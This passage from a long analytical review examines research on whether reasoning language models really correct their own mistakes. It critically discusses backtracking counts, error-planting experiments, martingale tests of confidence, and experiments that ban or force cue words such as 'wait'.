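D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" rather than a built-in way for models to correct themselves. But a hard problem can cause both a shift and a failure, so shifts may accompany failures without causing them.

The regression partly controls for differences between problems by using *problem fixed effects*, which give each problem its own baseline, so that it in effect compares attempts at the same problem. This reduced the disadvantage in mathematics from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3 for the smallest model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for the larger Qwen and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. Much of the raw difference therefore came from which problems attracted shifts.

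The remaining difference doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model can make a mistake in one attempt at a problem and not in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries one problem 100 times. In 70 attempts it makes no mistake, doesn't revise and gets the right answer. In the other 30 it makes a mistake. It detects the mistake and revises in 20 of these, and 10 of those end up right. The other 20 attempts with a mistake fail. Only 50% of the attempts with a revision are right, compared with 87.5% of those without one. Yet the model revised only when it had made a mistake, and revising raised its accuracy from 70% to 80%. Fixed effects can't remove this pattern, since all 100 attempts are at the same problem.

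The set-up may have added to the difference. The maths prompt limited responses to 750 tokens, so a model that changed its approach halfway had fewer tokens left to finish. The prompts also included instructions for some of the behaviour that the study counted, so these shifts were not purely spontaneous. The crossword prompt instructed the model to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, and the maths prompt instructed it to repeat its steps if it found an error.

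D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results on uncertainty also fit their conclusion poorly. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If shifts were a symptom of instability of this kind, they should be more common in high-entropy traces. In crosswords, the odds of a shift did about double for each standard deviation of entropy. But in mathematics, where shifts were associated with the clearest drop in accuracy, the odds fell by about 42%. The accuracy drop was also larger in the less uncertain traces, at 22.9 points compared with 7.4 in the most uncertain fifth. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro suggest that very uncertain maths traces may be erratic without clearly changing course. That may be right, but it makes "unstable" harder to define.

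The count is good evidence that, in these small models, an answer is less likely to be correct when the trace contains a shift. It doesn't show whether the shift caused the trouble or resulted from it. When D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider, its maths accuracy rose, so its unprompted shifts are a poor guide to how well it could do on a second attempt.

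### The figures for DeepSeek-R1

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro checked whether their findings extend to larger models by giving DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o the 500 maths problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The results for R1 are hard to rely on.

The paper's main text gives R1's shift rate as 0.40% to 0.60%, while a fuller table gives it as 4.70% to 5.17%. The lower figures match a run with one attempt per problem, in which only two or three of 500 traces contained a shift. The higher figures come from eight attempts per problem. More attempts should make the estimate more precise, but they shouldn't raise it about tenfold. At the higher rate, about 24 of those 500 traces should have contained a shift.

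R1's accuracy is even odder. In the fuller table, it gets only 51% to 54% of answers right, far below its published score and below GPT-4o's score in the same table. According to *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), MATH-500 is one of the easier benchmarks, and the best models score above 95% on it.

The most likely explanation is that R1 hit a token limit before it could answer. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used the same prompting format for R1 as for the small models, but they don't report whether the 750-token limit also applied. If it did, many attempts would have stopped before reaching an answer, because R1's traces often run to thousands of tokens. Strict matching of the answer format could also have lowered the score. GPT-4o was given only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, perhaps a thousand tokens, so any later shifts weren't counted. A shift rate of 5%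 or less would be surprising for R1's full traces, given how readily it switched methods on the round-table problem. These results are therefore weak evidence about revisions in large reasoning models.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues counted something closer to a change of answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked each place in every trace where the working reached a candidate for the final answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they reviewed.

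Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a *reflection*. A reflection is *confirmatory* if the answer stays the same (or is correct both times) and *corrective* if a wrong answer becomes right. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

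This is strong evidence that most of what looks like second thoughts in these models doesn't change the answer. It is weaker evidence about how well they correct mistakes, because the percentages include cases where there was no mistake left to correct. If a trace gives the wrong answer 398 and then the right answer 408 five times, it contains one corrective reflection and four confirmatory ones. Only 20% of its reflections are corrective, even though the final answer is right because of that correction. Accuracy gains are likewise measured over all traces, including those whose first answer was already right. If a model's first answer is right in 80 of 100 traces and its last answer in 83, the gain is only 3 points, but the model has corrected at least 3 of its 20 wrong answers, or 15%.

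The method also misses revisions made before the first candidate answer. If a model working out 17 × 24 writes 17 × 4 = 58, changes it to 68 and then adds up the total, the trace contains a single candidate answer, 408. Kang and colleagues' title, *First Try Matters*, is fair, but some of these first tries may already include corrected steps.

The models reflected more on the easier benchmarks, where they made fewer mistakes, than on the hard ones. If discovering errors were the main trigger for reflection, we would expect the reverse. Routine checking fits this pattern better, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because the first candidate answer arrived later in the trace on hard problems, which may have left less room for checks.

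Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from traces full of reflections. They took traces that stated the right answer more than six times, cut them after each of the first six candidate answers, and had the original model write a final answer from there. They then fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on each of the six sets, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on the traces with the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the traces with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and corrections of wrong first answers for only 0.3.

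When Kang and colleagues cut the traces short in this way, the final answer differed from the last candidate less than 0.5% of the time. Later reflections therefore had little influence on these answers, but the test covered only traces in which the model had kept returning to a correct answer. In a more general test, they stopped the models once a plausible candidate had appeared. This reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, so the later text was mostly unnecessary but did contribute to accuracy.

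### Revisions that come in bursts

Averages like these can hide differences in timing. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) looked at when models backtrack, using 6,000 traces in which Qwen3-8B attempted 60 AIME problems 100 times each. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored every line for how strongly that line retracted or redid earlier work. Rezazadeh and Davoodi grouped high-scoring lines into a *burst* when each began within 500 words of the one before.

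Correct traces often contained backtracking, and it tended to start earlier than in wrong traces. On the 2024 problems, with a fairly demanding cut-off for what counts as a strong backtrack, the first one typically came after about 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. About 77% to 80% of correct traces had at least one, compared with more than 98% of wrong traces.

Correct and wrong traces differed most near the end. In the last twentieth of a trace, about 1.7% of lines in correct traces were strong backtracks, compared with nearly 10% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also contained about four bursts of two or more backtracks, while correct traces contained about 1.2. Wrong traces had more bursts in every other combination of model and benchmark that Rezazadeh and Davoodi tried, though the difference was small on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

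Some researchers interpret early, isolated backtracking as healthy repair and late clusters of backtracking as instability. Problem difficulty complicates this interpretation, because the main comparisons of correct and wrong traces pool easy and hard problems. Easy problems therefore supply most of the correct traces, and hard ones most of the wrong traces. A model that has found the answer also has less reason to backtrack near the end than one that is still stuck.

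An example they print shows why a burst needn't be aimless. The model is looking for a number of the form 2 + 17t whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17². It reaches an equation with no solution, writes that this contradicts a theorem (Hensel's lemma) that guarantees one, and produces several lines of "wait" and "hold on". It then writes that it must have made a mistake in expanding (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1. This is a good place to look, because the equation has −16 where it should have −17 (2⁴ + 1 is 17). Judging by the text, this burst looks like a response to a real error, although the trace still ends with the wrong answer, 134 instead of 110.

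Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tried to predict failure from backtracking while a trace was still under way. After 2,000 words, their rule discarded 21.7% of the traces on the 2024 problems and 27.0% on the 2025 problems. The remaining traces were right 73.5% and 64.5% of the time, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% with no rule, so discarding traces at random would have done about as well. The rule did better than a fixed limit of 2,000 words, but that limit is extremely strict. At 12,000 words, the rule raised accuracy to 79.4% and 69.3%, but dropping every trace longer than that raised it slightly more. Bursts may be characteristic of failing traces without being much use for predicting failure early.

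### Whether changes of mind should be predictable

Suppose early backtracking did reliably predict failure. A rational thinker who could see the backtracking should then already have lost some confidence. This follows from the *martingale property*, which says that if pₜ is the probability a rational thinker gives to a claim now, and pₜ₊₁ is the probability they will give it later, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at t] = pₜ

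In words, the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the probability they hold now. Someone who is 60% confident that it is raining and is about to look out of the window knows that they will change their mind. They have a 60% chance of becoming certain that it is raining and a 40% chance of becoming certain that it isn't, which averages out at 60%. They can expect their confidence to change, but not to rise or fall on average, because if they expected it to rise, they should be more confident already. Woodard's Fran, who expects to drop today's belief tomorrow, breaks this rule.

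The property limits how much a model's confidence should rise after a check that almost always agrees. Suppose a model is 95% confident in an answer and, because its checks confirm 98% of such answers, assigns a 98% probability to the next check confirming this one. Even if a failed check would reduce its confidence to zero, a successful one should raise it only to 0.95/0.98, or about 96.9%. If the model became nearly certain after each routine recheck, its confidence would be rising predictably, which the property rules out.

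Researchers can test for this by asking a model for its probability before and after a stretch of reasoning, on many questions, and fitting

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = a + b·pₜ + error

For a rational thinker, a and b should both be zero. If b is positive, and high probabilities tend to rise while low ones fall, the model is becoming more entrenched in its initial view. Noise in the first measurement lowers b, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. Counts of changed answers can't replace this test because they don't record how confident the model was.

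The property applies only loosely to arithmetic. In standard probability theory, an ideal thinker is certain from the start that 17 × 24 is 408, so they have nothing to revise. A thinker with limited time shouldn't be able to predict which way further calculation will move their confidence.

A model that repeats every calculation out of habit can also pass the martingale test. Suppose such a model is right 90% of the time and is 90% confident in each answer, its attempts are independent, and two wrong attempts never give the same answer. Its two attempts will agree 81% of the time, and it should then be certain. When they disagree, its confidence in the first answer should drop to about 47%. Its average confidence in the first answer after checking is therefore 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.47, or 90%, the same as before. The model updates correctly on the evidence, even though nothing about the answer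 prompted the check. The test can therefore reveal bias in how a model arrives at its final answer, but it can't identify why the model reconsidered.

### The missing comparison

Counts can come close to measuring trigger sensitivity, but they don't isolate it, because random retries can also make a model change wrong first answers more often than right ones, as they did for the invented model that retried three results in ten. If a model changes 40 of 100 wrong first answers and 5 of 100 right ones, the difference of 0.35 suggests error detection but doesn't establish it.

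A count of revisions also relies on whatever errors the model happened to make. The wrong and right answers come from different problems, or from attempts that had already diverged, so a difference in how often the model revises them may have nothing to do with the error itself. Counts are even less able to show content sensitivity. A trace in which a model corrects 58 to 68 contains only that one slip, so testing for content sensitivity requires moving the slip and running the model again.

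## Experiments that plant an error in the trace

Researchers can study how a model responds to a mistake by planting one in its trace, rather than waiting for the model to make one. They take a trace that led to the right answer, change one step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue from the altered text. In the multiplication example, they would find a trace that reached 340 + 68 = 408, change the line to 340 + 58 = 398, and sample many continuations.

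Planting an error in the trace comes closer to testing content sensitivity than counting revisions can, because the experimenter can move the error while keeping the question and the model the same. Most of these experiments have used a simpler test of whether the model still gets the right answer.

### Bypass, correction and propagation

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model that writes out numbered steps but was not trained as a reasoning model. The questions came from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles). They kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps.

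On GSM8K, they either changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On the other two sets, they used five alterations in words:

- asserting a wrong answer with great confidence;
- ruling out the correct answer;
- reversing a conclusion;
- adding a misleading analogy;
- denying a factual premise.

They made each alteration a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the solution, which produced 21,238 continuations that they could label.

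In one of their examples, a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The altered step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. The model may continue with 8 apples without mentioning the error, which Jia and Mu call *silent bypass*. It may write "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7" and recover, which is *self-correction*. Or it may continue with 12 apples and get the wrong answer, which is *error propagation*.

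| Questions | Gemma's accuracy without alterations | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, Gemma almost always reached the right answer despite the planted error, and it almost never mentioned the error. On the hardest set, the error led it to a wrong answer about two times in five.

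Only GSM8K had altered numbers, so the table alone doesn't show that difficulty made the difference. Jia and Mu tried the other combinations of task and alteration. Altered words led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of GSM8K continuations, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of continuations on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic puzzles. On those puzzles, a number that was off by one did about as much damage as one that was more than doubled. Errors did more damage early in a solution (33.5%) than late (22.5%), partly because more steps remained for them to affect.

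Jia and Mu also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that learned to reason by imitating R1. It followed the planted error in 5.1% of continuations on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. They credit training that strengthened self-verification. But they planted the errors in the numbered solution that the model writes after its reasoning trace, not in the trace. If the trace was still in the input, the model had a correct solution to copy from. The model also answered only 38.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly before any error was planted, less than half its published score, so the questions left for the test may be unusually easy for it.

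### How much self-correction there was

The figures for error propagation depend mostly on the final answer. Whether the model corrects the error or ignores it, the final answer is right, so someone has to judge from the text which it did.

Jia and Mu gave most of the unclear cases to another language model, Claude Haiku, and then tested how much its instructions mattered. Across four versions, the share of recovered continuations classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The version used for the table counted a continuation as self-correction if it used the right number, even if it never mentioned the wrong one.

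Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with each other on 97.4%. But of the 119 continuations with a published label of self-correction, they classed 86 as silent bypass. They changed only 13 from silent bypass to self-correction. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so these proportions don't apply to the whole experiment. Still, explicit self-correction was probably much rarer than the 36.3% and 21.7% in the table.

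Even the 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. The annotators found that some of the supposed failures had correct answers. Usually, the software had mistaken a stray letter "A" in the text for the model's answer. In a small random sample, the annotators counted 6 of 25 continuations as error propagation, compared with 11 under the published labels. The hardest set still had the most error propagation.

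One disputed example shows why the boundary is hard to draw. The planted step gives the value of "not(True)" as True, which is wrong. Gemma continues with "not(True) and False = False and False = False" and gives the correct answer, False. It used the right value for "not(True)", but it may have either detected the error or evaluated the expression without taking the planted step into account. Gemma would have reached the same final answer even if it had accepted the error, because "True and False" is also False.

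### Getting past an error without a word

Silent bypass shows that a model can get past a mistake without writing anything that looks like reconsideration. Anyone who uses cue words to measure how often models respond to errors may therefore miss some responses, since a trace without "wait" can still contain one. This is philosophically unsurprising, since Hieronymi thinks people's beliefs usually change without a deliberate act of revision.

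But a model can get past an error without responding to it. Suppose a colleague changes a figure in the bookkeeper's ledger, and the bookkeeper adds up the month from the original receipts without looking at the ledger. Her total is correct, but she hasn't corrected the figure or changed her mind. Gemma's continuation with 8 apples may be similar. If it would have written 8 whether the planted number was 7, 9 or 3, the error didn't affect what it wrote.

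Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found cases where the error did affect the trace. They planted arithmetic mistakes at the start of traces by Qwen3-4B and three R1 distillates with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, the planted sum 3 + 4 = 6 led to a conclusion of $20 at the end of the trace, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18, without explaining the change. On GSM8K, the R1 distillates reached a right answer after an uncorrected trace in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the trace more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

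Phan and colleagues think the models detect the error internally. A model might instead ignore the trace and solve the problem again from the question. To test this, they hid the question so that the model had only the faulty trace, and the pattern persisted. This is good evidence that, in at least some cases, the model isn't starting over from the question. It could still be redoing the arithmetic from the numbers in the trace, since a model that adds 3 and 4 again will get 7 whether or not it noticed the trace's incorrect 6.

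Phan and colleagues also looked at mistakes that the models made themselves, and reported that recovery was rare, at 1.9% or less. That is a share of all traces, most of which had no mistake to recover from. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 17.5% of traces reached a wrong conclusion, including 1.9% that were followed by a right answer, so the model recovered from about 11% of its wrong conclusions. This is still far below its rate for planted errors. They infer that the models don't use their ability to criticise unless an error is planted. A simpler explanation is that a model tends to make its own mistakes on problems it can't solve, while an experimenter can plant one in a problem that is easy for the model.

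### What sets off expressions of doubt

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered traces in ways that included harmless changes as well as errors. They tested nine reasoning models on problems in maths, science and logic that every model had already solved. They interrupted each model's own trace at five points, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations:

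- a correct next step written by another model;
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far;
- random characters scattered through the current step;
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of the current step;
- an incorrect next step;
- an invented mathematical fact;
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

The models nearly always recovered. To see how, von Recum and colleagues had a language model label the next 20 sentences as expressing doubt or not. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. The proportion rose sharply after errors and noise, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

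Much of this doubt arose where there was no mistake. After an irrelevant paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution, which contained no mathematical error, a model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its two-digit number. After a correct step by another model, it wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct because" and gave a sound reason. The other model's step prompted the check, and the model then judged the step correctly.

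Doubt rose less after correct next steps than after incorrect ones, so it was also somewhat sensitive to error. The same outside model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote both kinds of step, so both should have been about equally foreign. This is some of the better evidence that mistakes themselves can prompt "wait", although the correct and incorrect steps also differed in wording and content.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect and made the models more assertive. Doubt appeared in only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased traces and 7.6% of those the models wrote next. On the maths problems, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it planted no error. Most of the models also wrote shorter traces, in several cases about 60% shorter.

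Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important way for models to recover. The result fits that conclusion, but losing the doubt may not have caused the drop. Paraphrasing changed the whole trace, while the other interventions changed a single step. It also replaced a reasoning model's prose with an ordinary chat model's, which may have led the reasoning model to finish sooner and skip useful steps of every kind.

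A further test on the logic problems added "Wait" right after each intervention. The share of traces from which a model usually recovered rose by less than one percentage point when the word followed an incorrect step, and by as much as 20.5 points when it followed the opening of an unrelated trace. The models already recovered from most incorrect steps without the word, so there was little room for improvement, but they tended to follow an unrelated opening for a while before returning to the problem.

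### Errors near the beginning

Other experiments have found much less recovery. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, for instance by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of" to "60% more than". The original model finished the solution in the same response, with no prompt to check its work. In a second version, every model continued from the same faulty openings, written by a different model.

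| Model (accuracy on GSM8K) | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

R1 did far better than the small models. QwQ, another reasoning model, did well only when the opening was in its own style. Some of the ordinary models also corrected themselves explicitly. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered opening uses 1.5. Llama calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the multiplier in the problem is 1.2 and changed the rate to $12. It identified the planted error and replaced it with the right value, as content sensitivity requires, but one case doesn't show how reliably it does this.

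Jia and Mu found that Gemma-2-9B got past about 96% of planted errors on GSM8K, while the larger Gemma model that Silver and colleagues tested reached the right answer only 12% of the time. Differences in the planted errors probably explain much of the gap. Nearly four-fifths of Jia and Mu's GSM8K alterations were swapped operators. If the swap left the result of the step unchanged, the model could continue with the right number. Silver and colleagues altered the openings of the traces, where a mistake can affect more of the later steps. Neither percentage is therefore a general measure of how well Gemma corrects errors.

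Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, made the most closely matched comparison. They took a model's own correct write-up of an AIME problem and removed the sentences that stated the answer outright. They then made a second copy and changed only the answer, by 1 or 10, wherever it remained in the working. They began a new trace with each copy, followed by the word "Alternatively".

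The 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct copy and 28.5% after the incorrect one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. A model that started over after "Alternatively" would have done equally well in both cases. These models evidently relied on the number in the text, even though the surrounding working supported a different one.

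The correct copies also show how often a model gives up a right answer, if we count every wrong final answer after a correct copy as a right answer given up. By that count, Qwen3-8B abandoned right answers in 28.6% of runs and recovered from wrong ones in 37.0%. The R1 distillate was more selective, abandoning right answers in 5.2% of runs and recovering from wrong ones in 28.5%. Since "Alternatively" was already in both the correct and incorrect copies, the experiment tests only what the models did after reopening the question, not whether an error would have led them to reopen it.

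Liao and colleagues also built a set of 53 hard problems, each with a faulty first step that a 7-billion-parameter model had written by itself. They kept only faulty steps that two R1 distillates had failed to recover from. Most other models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points when they had to continue from the faulty step, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing.

### The same error in someone else's message

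People often find a mistake more easily in someone else's work than in their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models do too, by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own response. The simplest error was that 1 + 1 is 3. When the user wrote this, the model explained that the answer was 2, but when the same sentence appeared in the model's own response, the model stopped without correcting it.

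Tsui calls the difference a *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

B = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's response) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

A score of 0 means the model recovers equally well from errors in its own response and errors in the user's message, and a score of 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own response. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 0.645. These failures can't be due to a lack of knowledge, because the same models corrected the same errors when they appeared in the user's message.

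Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off went from 4.5% right answers to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. The models could find the error but usually didn't check for it. Tsui added the "Wait", so the error didn't prompt it, but what the models wrote next corrected the mistake. Tsui added the word to answers that were already wrong, so these figures don't measure how many right answers it would spoil.

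Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own responses. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which contains far more cue words than the data for ordinary chat models.

The experiment doesn't establish that a model treats its own claims more leniently, although the term "blind spot" suggests this. The model hadn't written the planted errors in either condition. The position of the error also differs: after an error in the user's message, the model has to write a new response, while an error in the model's response may come at the end of a complete answer, where the most likely continuation is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who the text is attributed to from where it appears in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role.

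### Whether a planted error is the model's own

If someone types 58 into a trace and the model changes it to 68, the model may only have corrected someone else's error. That would not be a change of mind, because 58 was never its view.

This objection is weaker for language models than it would be for people. A person remembers what they wrote and why, but a model computes its next token from the text so far, and it would compute the same thing whether its sampler had drawn the 58 or an experimenter had typed it. If a model writes 58 at that point in one run out of twenty, planting the number recreates one of those runs. Von Recum and colleagues also found that recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which had written it. QwQ-32B recovered about as well from traces by a much weaker model (97.1%) as from its own (99.3%).

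The objection is stronger when the model would almost never have written the error. Silver and colleagues raise this problem with their own experiment, and suspect that the errors they planted were too easy to spot. They suggest choosing wrong continuations that the model is likely to produce.

Even a likely slip differs from a mistaken belief. A model that knows 17 × 4 is 68 has a good chance of catching a planted 58, but one that always treats 7 × 4 as 18 would calculate 58 itself and will probably keep it. Most planted errors resemble slips, because experimenters usually choose problems that the model has already solved. Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. Even when these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. High recovery rates for planted errors are therefore weak evidence of how often models find their own mistakes.

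*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to train small models to correct themselves in multiplication and sudoku. The training examples contained planted errors, each followed by an acknowledgment beginning "AH!" and then the correct step. The training didn't work, and more complicated ways of choosing where to put the errors didn't help. One possible reason is that the planted errors were too unlike the ones the models made.

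### Matching traces with different errors

The best test would use several copies of one trace, all cut at the same point, that differ only in which error they contain. Some copies should contain no error, and at least one of those should be odd in some harmless way. For 17 × 24, different explanations of the model's behaviour predict different results:

| Line before the cut | If the model locates errors | If it solves the problem again from the question | If it reacts to odd text |
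|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | Continues | Gets 408 | Continues |
| 340 + sixty-eight = 408 | Continues | Gets 408 | Starts again |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | Corrects 17 × 4 | Gets 408 | Starts again |
| 350 + 68 = 418 | Corrects 17 × 20 | Gets 408 | Starts again |
| 340 + 68 = 398 | Corrects the addition | Gets 408 | Starts again |

A capable model might get 408 in every row, so the experimenter has to record which step the model singles out as well as its final answer.

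None of the experiments above does all of this. Liao and colleagues used matched traces with and without an error, but don't report whether the models responded differently to answers off by 1 than to answers off by 10. Von Recum and colleagues used correct and incorrect steps at the same point, but the steps differ in more than the error. Jia and Mu planted several errors in each solution, but their three labels don't record which step a correction was about.

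*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used a similar design to test models that grade other models' work. Researchers made four altered versions of each of 720 solutions. One version changed only the final answer, and another changed the same number wherever it appeared, so that the working supported the wrong answer. Three judge models then assessed the original and all four altered versions of each solution. This shows that matched errors are practical on a fairly large scale, but the judges were reading finished solutions, not continuing traces of their own.

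The design could also use errors the model makes itself. An experimenter would run a model many times on the same problem, keep the runs in which it wrote 58, and make a copy of each with the 58 and the total corrected. Only the corrected copy is edited, so the error is the model's own. The model would rarely make such errors on easy problems and might be unable to correct them on hard ones, so the most useful problems would be those it gets wrong only some of the time.

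## Experiments that force, suppress or alter the revision

Besides planting errors for a model to respond to, experimenters can change the response itself. They can forbid the words that announce a revision, insert those words where the model didn't write them, or alter a check the model has already written. Most of these experiments concern uptake, meaning whether the final answer depends on the revision, but some also provide evidence about what triggers the revision.

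### Banning "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing cue words. They drew up a list of 17 words from 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME. It includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as more common words such as "but", "however", "check", "again", "maybe" and "now". During generation, they lowered the score of every token containing a listed word so that the sampler would almost never pick it. They excluded accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

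They tested three reasoning models on the AIME and the AMC, an easier American mathematics competition. Each cell shows accuracy without and with the ban, and how much shorter the traces became.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (30% shorter) | 73.3% → 71.3% (16% shorter) | 66.7% → 68.0% (31% shorter) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (28% shorter) | 70.0% → 69.3% (26% shorter) | 59.3% → 62.7% (23% shorter) |
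| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (13% shorter) | 81.3% → 83.3% (16% shorter) | 66.7% → 64.4% (14% shorter) |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. None of the AIME differences is larger than 3.3 points, which is one problem on a 30-problem exam. The ban lowered accuracy more on questions about images. Kimi-VL, a smaller model that reasons about pictures, wrote traces about half as long and lost 3.4 points on average, including 7.3 points on the set it found hardest. The text models evidently needed their reasoning but not the banned words, since prompting them to skip reasoning lowered their accuracy far more than the ban did. QwQ's score on the 2025 AIME, for instance, fell from 66.7% to 40.0%.

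The habit explanation predicts this result. The invented model that retries at random spoils as many answers as it repairs, so its accuracy wouldn't fall if the ban stopped its retries. But a model that really corrects its mistakes might also do just as well under the ban, by using different words to correct them. Wang and colleagues point out that their method doesn't stop models from reflecting. In one trace written under the ban, Qwen3-32B solves an equation, notes that one root is extraneous and discards it.

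Overall accuracy also combines changes that can offset each other, since under the ban a model might repair fewer wrong answers but also abandon fewer right ones. Shorter traces have another advantage, because Wang and colleagues marked an attempt wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before the reasoning ended. To measure the ban's effect on revisions, they would have had to compare how many wrong and how many right intermediate answers the models replaced with and without it.

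### Asking for a second attempt

After a model had answered a question, D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked it the question again with the same settings and the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of its 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. In crosswords, its accuracy rose only from 9.7% to 10.2%, with 5,380 pairs going from wrong to right and 5,004 from right to wrong.

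The larger models had mixed results. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained 6.0 points in mathematics, on a much smaller sample, and Llama lost 4.2. Dividing the number of changes by the number of right or wrong first answers shows how selective each model was:

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Right at second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
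| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 7.2% | 62.0% | 10.2% |

The same sentence followed right and wrong answers alike, so it gave the model no information about whether there was an error. Any selectivity in the changes had to come from the model. The forced cue therefore holds the trigger fixed and tests whether the model then changes wrong answers and keeps right ones. The smallest Qwen model was hardly selective in mathematics. It corrected 23% of its wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. These figures leave out wrong answers that became different wrong answers, so the model may have changed somewhat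 more than 23% of its wrong answers.

If d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had simply run the same prompt twice, without the cue, both runs would have had the same expected accuracy, and changes from wrong to right would have been about as common as changes from right to wrong. The crossword counts are close to this pattern, but the mathematics counts for the smallest model are not, so something about the second pass helped there.

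The doubt may not have caused the improvement. The cue also included "Let's think this through step by step," which is close to an instruction that researchers have known since 2022 to improve answers without any mention of a mistake. The three other wordings that D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried also combined doubt with advice to work carefully. If the second input included the first attempt, the model had a draft to build on and up to 750 more tokens to finish it. A better control would keep the second pass the same but replace the doubt with something neutral, such as "Let's continue step by step."

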